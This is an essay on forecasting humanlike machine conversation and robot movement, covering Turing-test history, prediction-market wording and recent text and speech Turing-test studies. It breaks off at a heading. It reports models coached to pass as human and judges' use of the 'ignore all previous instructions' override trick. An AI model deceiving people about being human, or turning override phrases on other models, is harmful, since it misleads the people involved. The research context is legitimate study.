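# Forecasting when machines will talk and move like people, and how to score the forecasts

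## What is being predicted, and why it is hard to judge

People have predicted humanlike machines for about as long as there have been electronic computers. They have predicted that a machine will hold a conversation nobody can tell from a person's, and that a robot will walk, reach and handle objects as people do. Many of these predictions come with a date, and many rest on the argument that engineers already have the techniques and only need to combine them. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, found that forecasters were about equally confident whether they thought artificial intelligence (AI) was impossible or nearly here.

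Predictions about when machines will talk and move like people are hard to judge partly because forecasters often don't say what would have to happen for a prediction to come true.

### Three claims in one

A forecast such as "machines will soon be like us" can mean that a machine will converse like a person, that a robot will move like a person, or that one machine will do both. Suppose a program in a data centre chats so well that strangers take it for human, while another company's robot walks around a warehouse and lifts boxes much as a porter would. The claims about conversation and movement are then both true, but the combined claim is still false because no single machine does both. If we judge all three claims by the same standards, the combined claim can never be more probable than the less probable of the other two. In practice it should be less probable than either, since someone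 also has to combine the two abilities in one machine.

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish timeline predictions, which give a date for some milestone, from plans, which claim only that anyone who carried out a particular scheme would succeed. The argument that the parts exist and someone just has to join them is a plan. It could be correct and still give no date, because perhaps nobody will pay for the attempt.

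### Turing's game and his forecast

The usual measure of how well machines converse is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and, later in the paper, the woman's part to a man. This is the three-party form of the test, in which the judge talks to a machine and a person and must say which is the person.

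Turing had the players in his imitation game type their answers because he wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator may not ask for a demonstration, so a win is no evidence of how well a machine can move.

Turing expected that in about fifty years, so around 2000, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. That is unusually easy to check. It has a date, a length of conversation and a threshold. Even so it leaves room for argument. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so 70% describes a judge who still does clearly better than chance, and a machine that fools people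 in three games out of ten. Earlier in the same paper Turing had suggested a stiffer standard, namely whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. A machine could meet the forecast and miss that standard. Armstrong and colleagues, who are careful about such things, give the forecast once as a 30% pass rate by 2000 and once as the prediction that an AI will pass the test by 2000, which most readers would take for something stronger. (GPT-4.5, a language model from the company OpenAI, has since cleared either bar: Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges picked it as the human in 73% of five-minute games when its instructions told it to play a humanlike character.)

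Besides his famous forecast, Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, educated opinion and the ordinary use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is hard to judge because it is unclear whose opinion counts and how much contradiction would make the forecast wrong.

Turing based his forecast on two beliefs: he thought the problem was mainly one of programming, and that the engineering would probably keep up. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that about sixty people working steadily at that pace for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That comes to roughly a billion digits. The estimate assumes that the programmers know what to write, and Turing himself wanted a quicker method, which was to build a machine that resembles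 a child's mind and then teach it.

### Harnad's robot

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) objected that people can do much more than type. They also recognise real things, pick them up and describe them. His Total Turing Test requires a robot to do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from how real people do it. Harnad intended this to be much harder than chatting while crossing a room. He argued that if researchers settle for less, they can build any number of toy models that solve a small part of the problem and never scale up.

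He later arranged the tests as a ladder in *Minds, Machines and Turing*. The bottom rung covers fragments of human ability, the next covers conversation by letter, and the one after that covers everything a person does with senses and limbs. Higher rungs concern the candidate's inner workings. Movement alone has no rung of its own, so a robot that walked exactly like a human but could not hold a conversation would sit at the bottom among the fragments, however impressive it looked on film.

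Harnad also doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test without a robot's abilities. Someone learning a language from a dictionary alone would look up each unknown word only to find more unknown words, so at some point words have to connect with things, and he thought that seeing and handling things made the connection. He added that many animals act competently in the world without language, but he knew of none that had language without that competence. French goes further in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, arguing that a judge who ran the typed test rigorously could catch anything that had not lived a human life in a more or less human body. He regards this as a defect and compares the test to a strength test with a 25-tonne rock, which would certainly prove the strength of anyone who passed, but which nobody ever passes.

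If Harnad is right, a forecaster cannot treat conversation and movement as separate events, because a machine won't converse really well until it is a robot that can also move. The GPT-4.5 result counts only partly against this, since the program passed a five-minute test without a body, but Harnad's typed test had no time limit and could last a lifetime. His doubt that a program without a body could pass therefore looks wrong for short conversations and remains open for much longer ones. Two people who both say "passes the Turing test" may have quite different events in mind.

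### Moravec's paradox

Talk and movement may instead arrive years apart. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in a 1988 book that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Others have given the name Moravec's paradox to the idea that what people find easy can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

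Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to computers that already reasoned about as well as college freshmen. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed altogether. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a machine to find and move the pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec attributed this gap between reasoning and physical skill to evolution. Our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain had become very good at it. Abstract reasoning was perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people were not very good at it in absolute terms. He estimated that average computers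 of the day were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

On this account, a machine might reason well long before it could clear a table. Moravec himself also made the joining argument, expecting that in the 2030s engineers would combine a reasoning program with a robot able to simulate its surroundings.

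In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan (2026) argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says that nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are dull, and avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they make no progress on them. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the selection itself produces a pattern. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. He thinks the paradox is no reason to feel safe from a sudden advance in robotics.

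The objection about sampling seems right. Conversation also fits the paradox poorly, because most people find it as effortless as walking. Moravec grouped common-sense knowledge with perception and movement as areas where machines lagged, so a strict reader of the paradox in 1991 would hardly have expected machines to converse early. The paradox is still a useful reminder that talking and moving pose different engineering problems. Progress on one has often not advanced the other, so a forecaster should give each its own date. However, the paradox cannot be used to estimate how far apart those dates will be.

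### Looking human, moving like a human, doing what a human can do

"Humanlike" is ambiguous for bodies in a way that it is not for typed text, because it can refer to appearance, movement or ability. A shop-window dummy looks human but does nothing. A robot might copy a dancer's steps closely but be unable to load a dishwasher. A machine can also do a person's job without looking or moving like one. Moravec describes a vehicle, developed by Hitachi in the 1980s, that had five wheels on telescoping stalks and climbed stairs by lifting one wheel at a time while it stood on the other four.

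Neither Turing nor Harnad cared about looks. Harnad thought film robots had already taught audiences not to judge a robot by its appearance. But he cared about both the result and the manner, since his robot must do what people do, indistinguishably from them. Moravec cared mostly about the result, and expected the first general-purpose robots to roll because legs used too much power. A wheeled box with two arms could therefore fulfill a prediction of "robots that do the housework", but not a prediction of a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human body plan) that moves about the kitchen as a cook does.

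### Demonstrations, products and widespread use

The other ambiguity is over what counts as arrival. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish invention (developing new methods), innovation (developing products that people can use), and adoption and diffusion (the spread of use). For machines that talk and move, these stages correspond to a laboratory demonstration, a product on sale, and widespread use. Combining the three claims with the three stages gives nine different predictions, and a carelessly worded headline can refer to any of them.

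The gaps between stages can be long. After the Edison electric company opened its first central generating station, the gains took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor write that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, whereas the program AlphaZero taught itself board games in hours. A game program can play itself millions of times at no risk, but a self-driving car has to learn from mistakes made on real roads, so its developers can expand trials only gradually. Robots that work among people seem much more like self-driving cars in this respect.

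Demonstrations deserve particular suspicion. Moravec complained in 1991 that one fashionable technique after another had produced a few simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. But his list of fads included neural nets, the technique behind the later breakthrough in vision, so a technique may still succeed after its early demonstrations have led nowhere for twenty years.

Even widespread use can be measured in different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Whether a prediction of widespread use by that date was right depends on which figure its author meant.

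### Four terms

A *forecast* is the probability that a stated event will happen, or a spread of probability over the dates when it might happen. For example, "there is a 70% chance of rain here tomorrow" is a forecast, but "it looks like rain" isn't, because it gives no probability, place or date.

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened. Two friends who bet on a white Christmas need to agree beforehand on the place, the hours, and whether flakes that melt on the pavement count. A question with vague criteria cannot be settled, but precise criteria may be so narrow that they miss what people wanted to know. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus had a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" whose criteria came down to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95% chance by 2040, but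 Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the definition is too watered down to tell us much about how AI will affect the world.

A *base rate* is how often events of the same kind happened, or predictions of the same kind came true, in the past. If a commuter's train ran late on ten of the last fifty mornings, the base rate for lateness is 20%.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases from which the base rate comes. A couple wondering whether their builder will finish the kitchen on time could look at that builder's earlier jobs or at every kitchen refit in the street. The answers may differ a good deal, and neither choice is plainly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues report some evidence that reasoning from similar cases improves accuracy, but they observe that people who do it rarely justify how they grouped the cases. Humanoids have no obvious reference class, and a forecaster could group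 them with self-driving cars, household appliances, or earlier promises about AI.

### The order of work

The forecaster words the question first, so that nobody can change the criteria later to suit the result. The forecaster then assesses machine conversation and robot movement, each on its own evidence, and after that whether engineers can combine the two in one machine. The next step is to use base rates to temper the enthusiasm that studying new technology closely tends to produce. The forecaster sets a probability only after these steps. Once the date has passed, someone has to score the forecast. Most predictors skip this step, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks has publicly scored dated predictions of his own.

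## Wording a question that can be settled

A forecast can depend heavily on how the question is worded. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten considered whether a song made by AI would reach the top 20 before 2027. The reader asked whether a song would count if people wrote it and an AI sang it, or if a person wrote it but took the backing tracks from thousands of AI-generated loops. The reader's estimate ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the answers.

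Before anyone can score the forecast "Machines will soon converse and move convincingly", someone has to choose the judges, the length of the conversation, the robot's tasks, the pass mark, the deadline and the referee. Nearly every choice changes the probability that the forecast comes true.

### Judges and conversations

Skilled judges make a pass less likely. Jones and Bergen ran their text test with undergraduates and people recruited online, and the students were slightly harder to fool. This may be because, as UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* points out, students could quiz each other about the campus and other things they had in common. Someone who had spent months studying the mistakes language models make would presumably do better than either group.

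The result also depends on how hard the judges and human players try. A bored judge makes it easier for the machine to pass, and so does a human player who jokes about being a robot. Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, mostly using play money, and the price serves as a rough probability. Its *AGI When?* has draft criteria for an "adversarial" test, in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine and the human players do their best to show that they are human.

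Longer conversations also lower the probability that a machine will pass. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of giving itself away in any given minute. It would get through a five-minute chat undetected about 90% of the time, but a two-hour interview only about 9% of the time. In practice the chance varies from minute to minute, and a suspicious judge will press harder, but passing a five-minute test is still weak evidence that a machine would pass a two-hour one.

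A spoken test is harder to pass than a typed test of the same length, because the machine has to convince the judge with its voice, timing and reactions to interruptions as well as its words. Forecasters should therefore give the machine a lower probability of passing, unless the organisers use an audio connection so poor that it hides the flaws in its speech.

### What the robot does, and how often

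Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, probably makes the biggest difference. A hidden operator supplies the perception and judgement that the machine lacks, so if the criteria allow one, the question is mostly about motors and grippers and deserves a much higher probability. A ban should apply only to the test, because people often teach a robot a task by teleoperating it through the task hundreds of times, as the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The criteria should also specify whether an attempt still counts if a remote helper spends ten seconds freeing a stuck robot.

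A question is less likely to resolve YES if the robot must work in an unfamiliar setting. Holson published fifteen challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a key, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence had completed eleven of the fifteen. Holson was impressed, but warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. A question about tasks in the developer's own laboratory could therefore resolve YES well before the same question about strangers' kitchens.

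A higher required success rate makes YES less likely, but whoever writes the question also has to say what the rate measures. If clearing a table takes ten steps and the robot gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes the whole job only about 60% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise the 95% figure, even though a householder would care about the 60%.

A machine can meet the terms of a question much more easily if one demonstration settles it than if it needs repeated trials. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and its developer can film all ten and delete the failures.

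### Deadlines and referees

If everything else stays the same, a later deadline cannot lower the probability. Whoever writes the question should also specify what has to happen before the deadline. A team might run a successful trial in November and publish the results the following summer. If the deadline falls between the two, honest people could disagree about whether the event came in time.

Even careful criteria leave some cases unclear, so somebody has to rule on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compares how two large prediction markets do this. Kalshi has a staff member with good judgment decide. Polymarket leaves the decision to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on a verdict and lose them to the other side if they are in the minority. Each voter therefore wants to vote with the majority, which usually means voting for the truth, since that is the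 easiest answer for strangers to converge on.

A question is more likely to resolve YES if the person judging it wants that answer. One Manifold market, *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, takes its wording from a list of predictions by the Forbes writer Rob Toews. It resolves to whatever Toews later says about his own prediction, even if the market's creator disagrees. Traders therefore have to forecast both what people will be talking about and how generously Toews will grade himself.

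### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The best-known attempt to write proper rules for a Turing test is a $20,000 bet between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It was intended to be the first bet on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for wagers on the distant future. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. The money goes to the winner's chosen charity. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor argued that people learn mostly from experience, much of which nobody has written down, so a machine that learned from books would not fool a smart judge. Kurzweil expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain, and thought that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence.

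Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. Each bettor names one member of a committee, and the two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", the people who compete with the machine, and the judges must not know the foils. Each judge then interviews the machine and all three foils by text message for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. None of the candidates has to tell the truth about their lives. At the end, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The machine has to clear two bars:

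- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median rank of two or more of the foils.

This is far stricter than a five-minute test with a volunteer. It also rules out some odd ways to cheat, such as using foils helped by brain implants or a computer.

The rules require at least three trials in a session, each with its own interviews and votes, but do not specify how many the machine has to win. A machine that nobody can tell from a person would pass a single trial 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time, if the judges ranked the four candidates at random and called only the bottom one a machine. In a session of three trials, it would pass about 92% of the time if it needed one win, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. The committee will have to choose the number, and two of its members represent people with opposite interests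 in that choice.

The bettors can also agree to change the rules, and one permitted reason is that the rules turn out not to fit Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. This might well come up. Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful language models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Kapor could reasonably say that he didn't bet on humanlikeness.

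A test may not decide the bet. Under the general rules of Long Bets, the bettors decide who won if both are alive and agree, and otherwise the foundation decides. One trader in the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose under a strict reading of the rules, but that either man might concede anyway. So far, Kurzweil has been cautious about declaring the test passed. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a public event that it was human. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected many dubious claims before a program truly passed.

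Forecasters disagree widely about this test. In September 2025, 524 people on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave it an 85% chance. Two months later, Manifold traders gave the same test 52%, according to the related markets listed under Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The two crowds and their incentives differ, but the 33-point gap still seems too large to come only from different views about what language models can do. Doubts about whether anyone will enter a suitable machine, and about how the committee will count its wins, could easily account for part of it.

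We can infer little about either man's confidence from the stakes. Long Bets allows only even odds, so a bettor who was 55% sure would put down the same money as one who was 99% sure.

### A robot that the public takes for a person

Forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023) predict when the general public will judge a humanoid robot indistinguishable from humans. In December 2024, the median prediction of 63 forecasters was February 2050. The middle half of the forecast ran from 2037 to 2073, with a 13% chance that this judgment would not come before 2100. By November 2025, the question had 66 forecasters and a median of August 2056.

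We can't conclude much from the extra six years, because the group was small and the shift is minor beside a middle range of 36 years. The wording matters more. "Indistinguishable" covers skin, hair and eyes as well as movement, so a robot that cooked and chatted perfectly would fail if it had a metal face. "The general public" could mean passers-by who glance at the robot across a street or a panel that spends an afternoon with it, and the panel would be a much harder test. A forecaster needs to settle these points before choosing a date.

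Another Metaculus question shows how much a different standard can matter. In October 2026, its roughly 1,900 forecasters had a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI system". The criteria, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, include a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the players can send text, images and audio files. The system must also have enough robotic skill to assemble a model car, but one demonstration is enough and the robot's appearance doesn't matter. So forecasters expect a machine that can talk for two hours and build a model car about 26 years before one that the public takes for a person. The figures come from different crowds, about a year apart, but most of the difference surely comes from what the two questions require.

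### Robotics' "ChatGPT moment"

In April 2024 the venture capitalist Josh Wolfe told Bloomberg's finance podcast *Odd Lots* that robotics would soon have a moment like the one when ChatGPT made everyone notice chatbots. A Manifold user created a market, *Bloomberg Odd Lots with Josh Wolfe*, on whether that moment would come by the end of 2025.

The market would resolve YES if Wolfe or either of the podcast's hosts, Tracy Alloway and Joe Weisenthal, publicly said that robotics had crossed the threshold. Otherwise the market's creator would decide, looking for advances that caught the public's attention, robots that took instructions in ordinary language, and robots that could do many tasks in many places.

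Naming the referees at least ensures that somebody can settle the question. But as one trader observed, the three could make the market resolve YES whenever they felt like it, since a remark from any one of them was enough. Wolfe also had some reason to be generous, because his firm invests in the field. Both facts should push the probability of YES up a little.

The fallback was no clearer, and traders disagreed about whether the public had to be able to use the robots. One asked whether good early reviews of a home robot from the company 1X would count. Others thought the fallback required mass availability, and one pointed out that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, which no physical product could match. If robots had to match that, the question could only resolve NO.

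The price stood at 8% in September 2025 and 3% in November. Manifold's *Markets by The Not Too Distant Future*, the creator's page, now lists the market as resolved at 1%, so it evidently ended in NO. That was a sensible result under most readings of the question, but we can learn little from it about how far robots had come. People were still using the phrase after the deadline. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2025 that the moment for general robotics was "just around the corner". OODA Loop's *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* reports that a year later he said it was "nearly here".

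### Three specimen questions

The following questions put the choices above into practice. All three have a deadline of 31 December 2029.

- **Q1 (talk).** In a preregistered live spoken three-party test of ten minutes, judges pick the machine as the human at least half the time.
- **Q2 (movement).** A robot without teleoperation completes at least 90% of whole household tasks across 30 homes it has never seen.
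- **Q3 (both together).** In such homes one robot meets the Q2 standard while conversing, and observers do no better than chance at telling its autonomous sessions from sessions in which a hidden person controls and voices the same robot.

"Preregistered" means that the researchers publish their plan before they collect any data, so they cannot change the pass mark afterwards. None of the questions requires a robot with legs, so one on wheels could satisfy Q2 and Q3. All of them require somebody to run the test. If nobody has done so by the deadline, the answer is NO, however good the machines have become. This matters least for Q1, which needs a few hundred volunteers and a decent audio link, and much more for Q3, which needs robots, operators, observers and thirty households willing to take part.

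For Q1, a machine that judges cannot tell from a person would be picked as the human half the time on average, so it would have only about an even chance of reaching the mark in any one study. A machine can do better by seeming more human than the human, as GPT-4.5 did in text. But careless judges who choose at random would also pick the machine half the time, so even a very unconvincing machine could reach the mark. Jones and Bergen guarded against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which judges picked as the human only about 23% of the time. Q1 can be fixed by adding a similarly weak program, with a voice, to the same study and throwing out the result unless judges pick that program as the human well under half the time.

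Q2 requires whole tasks because of the arithmetic of steps, and unseen homes because of Holson's sock. But it leaves the choice of tasks open, so a company could have its robot switch on lamps in thirty living rooms and report a success rate of 100%. To prevent this, an independent organiser should publish a list of ordinary jobs in advance, such as loading a dishwasher or making a bed, and draw ten at random for each home. Each job should have a time limit and a description of the finished state. If we treat jobs as independent, a robot whose true success rate is 85% would reach 90% by luck about one time in three with one job per home, but only about one time in a hundred with ten.

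Q3 is the hardest to word. An earlier Manifold market, *Will We Have a C-3PO Level Humanoid Robot by EOY 2025?*, also required one machine to both walk and talk. People can check two of its criteria, having two legs and matching the language ability of a 2024 chatbot. It also required a personality "perceived as self-aware", but didn't make clear who had to perceive it. Q3 replaces the personality requirement with a comparison that observers can get right or wrong.

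The comparison uses the same body in both conditions. If a person washed up in one kitchen and a robot in another, anyone could tell them apart by the skin or the noise of the motors, and the test would measure how well the robot's body was made. The World Economic Forum's *Can machines think?* (2019) describes a "Multimodal Turing Test" that includes appearance, along with movement, voice and how well the AI works with its body. That suits someone who wants to build a lifelike android. Q3 is about whether the machine can run a body and a conversation at once as a person would, so both conditions need the same arms, speaker and synthetic voice, and should differ only in whether a person or a machine is in control. Researchers have already used this design on a small scale, without speech, with a humanoid robot called iCub.

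But a shared body creates another loophole. If the hidden person has clumsy controls and a half-second delay, they will move and talk as awkwardly as a bad program, and the robot will pass because observers can't tell the two apart. The fix is to use practised operators whose own sessions must meet the 90% standard, and to check that the same observers can tell those sessions from ones run by a simple scripted program. This check would also expose a study with too few observers to detect a real difference.

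Q3 includes the Q2 standard, so it cannot be more probable than Q2, but it does not include the Q1 standard. A judge in Q1 can ask about anything for ten minutes, while an observer in Q3 hears talk during housework and compares it with a person speaking through a robot. A machine might pass Q3 and fail Q1, so a forecaster has to estimate how the two are related from evidence about real conversations.

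## How human-like machine conversation is now

Q1 concerns ten minutes of live speech, but most of the good evidence is about typed conversation. Language models already pass for people in typed chats of five and fifteen minutes. Voice systems tested in 2025 did far worse. Systems released since then have much better timing, but it is less clear that they sound like people.

### Typed conversation

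In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) report the experiments they first released as a preprint in 2025 and add a longer one. Each judge held two chats at once on a split screen and wrote the first message in each. Messages were limited to 300 characters and games to five minutes.

The judges were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to find. They played 1,023 games, with a median of only eight messages per game.

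The table shows how often judges picked each machine as the person. LLaMa-3.1-405B is a language model from Meta, GPT-4o is an older model from OpenAI, and "persona" means the model had instructions to play a particular character.

| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
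| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A judge who talks to both partners at once can ask them the same question and compare their answers, which should make the machine easier to identify. In earlier three-party tests, judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time. Judges compared GPT-4.5 with a real person in every game, and when it used the persona, they still judged it to be the human in most games in both groups.

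The evidence that LLaMa passed is weaker. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges do not do significantly better than chance. LLaMa met that rule even among the students, who picked it as the human 45% of the time, but it would have failed Q1, which requires at least 50%. With only 108 games, LLaMa's true rate among students could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 55%, so the study was too small to show whether students could tell it from a person.

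Adding a persona to the prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. The persona was a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Even without it, each language model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human, along with the rules, recent news, and details that the human players would know, such as the psychology courses on offer that term. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a script from the 1960s, although it was one of the best language models of its day.

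Jones and Bergen argue that the coaching does not undermine the result, since every program needs instructions and a language model without them would say it was an AI. That seems right for our purposes, because Q1 does not forbid the organisers from coaching the machine. But good coaching took some effort. The researchers tried five prompts and seven models before choosing the ones they used. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. The human players had no such coaching, and might have done better with instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

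A common objection is that five minutes with an untrained judge is too easy a test, and the transcripts give it some support. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing language models, such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because language models are trained on many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when the reason they gave was that the partner didn't know something.

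Anyone who reads the paper before judging will know to try strange messages first. However, Jones and Bergen can't tell whether those messages helped the judges or whether better judges happened to send them.

The researchers answered part of the objection with a further study that tripled the length of the games. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 fifteen-minute games, with no option to finish early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the same persona to GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. In the five-minute games on Prolific, they had picked LLaMa in 65% and ELIZA in 27%. Either drop could be due to chance, but longer chats probably help judges somewhat.

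Q1's ten minutes fall between the two lengths, so a typed version of Q1 would be practically settled already. That conclusion does not extend to the two-hour interviews in the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. As next steps, Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, expert judges, rewards for accuracy, and practice with feedback.

### Spoken conversation

The best evidence on speech comes from Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*. They ran what they describe as the first Turing test for speech-to-speech systems, which take spoken input and answer in speech. In a recording studio, 28 people from ten countries and regions talked in English or Chinese with nine systems, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3. Most dialogues lasted 20 to 60 seconds.

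The researchers then turned the test into an online game. Players listened to a recording and said whether the second speaker was a person or a machine, and a public leaderboard gave them some incentive to answer correctly. By 15 September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgments. They judged the machines to be human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system, and real people to be human in 87% of trials in English and 70% in Chinese.

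The 50% pass mark used by Li and colleagues seems too low for a test with one voice at a time. If players judged real people to be human 87% of the time, a machine they judged human 55% of the time would pass despite being noticeably less convincing. A rough calculation makes the figures comparable with Q1. Suppose a judge hears a machine and a person, judges each separately, picks the one that sounded human, and tosses a coin if both or neither did. A machine judged human 31% of the time would then beat a person about 22% of the time at the English rate for recognising people and about 30% at the Chinese rate, which is roughly how ELIZA did in the typed test.

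Li and colleagues had people rate the dialogues on 18 features to find out what revealed that the systems were machines. The systems came close to people in keeping track of what the speaker had told them, following a logical thread and pronouncing words correctly. Their speech sounded less human because the rhythm was too regular, the stress was weak or fell on the wrong words, and there were few natural pauses, breaths or "ums". They conveyed emotion weakly in their choice of words and even more weakly in their voices.

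The systems also had an irritating personality. They agreed, apologised and thanked people far too much, and their speech sounded like written prose. In the researchers' example, a user mentions a five-day trip around Korea and the system calls it an amazing, fantastic choice.

The researchers also used speech synthesisers to perform whole dialogues, some from lightly edited scripts of real conversations and some from scripts that GPT-4o wrote. Players took these dialogues for human less often than real people, but more often than most of the live systems. So the quality of the synthetic voice explains only part of the live systems' failure to pass as human. They also had trouble responding appropriately to another speaker.

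Several features of the design made things easier for the machines. Players could only listen, so nobody could ask an awkward question or talk nonsense to see what happened. The researchers evened out the pauses in the recordings, which hid slow replies. They removed many human dialogues with interruptions, because most systems couldn't produce anything similar, and threw out dialogues in which a system admitted to being an AI. The machines failed anyway, and a live ten-minute test with the same systems would probably have gone worse for them. (A judge in a live test also has to keep up their own side of the conversation, and might miss things that a listener at home would catch.)

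The prompts, however, may have held the machines back. The researchers gave the systems a role, such as the speaker's mother or a friend back from holiday, and sometimes asked them to sound more human. This was much less direction than Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5, which also did badly without a persona. Better prompts might well have reduced the flattery and formality, though they would have helped less with the breathing and misplaced stress. Some of the human dialogues also came from existing datasets, so differences in recording conditions could have helped players tell humans from machines.

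Familiarity with AI seems to help people recognise machine voices. Players who knew AI best were right 79% of the time, against 64% for those who knew it least. In typed chats, Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor regular use of chatbots made a consistent difference. The voice recordings contained more clues than the players used. Li and colleagues trained a program to rate the 18 features and classify each dialogue from its ratings, and it was right 96% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

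### From a chain of programs to one model

Most people's idea of a talking computer comes from systems that take strict turns. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes how the original voice mode of ChatGPT chained three programs together. With the program that decides when to start, the chain has four steps:

1. A turn detector decides that the user has finished speaking, usually because of a silence.
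2. A recogniser turns the speech into text.
3. A language model writes a reply.
4. A synthesiser reads the reply aloud.

Each step adds delay. The speech recogniser passes on only the words, so the language model cannot distinguish a cheerful "fine" from a bitter one.

The next generation replaced the last three steps with a single model that worked directly on sound. It kept more of the speaker's tone and answered faster, but it still had to wait for the turn detector. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the system cuts the user off if the detector guesses too early and replies late if it guesses too late. A program that listens for silence can't easily distinguish someone who has paused to remember a name from someone who has finished speaking.

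A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time, as people do. It decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, stop or interrupt, so it doesn't need a separate turn detector. NVIDIA, which has released an open full-duplex model called PersonaPlex, credits an earlier model, Moshi, with introducing the ability to listen and speak at once.

In GPT-Live, the full-duplex model handles the conversation, passes difficult questions to a larger language model, and works the answers in when they arrive. This is useful for customers but matters less for Q1, because judges in the typed test tended to be right when they picked the partner who didn't know something as the human. A machine might therefore be more likely to pass if it said it didn't know the answer.

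### Reply timing, interruptions and "mhmm"

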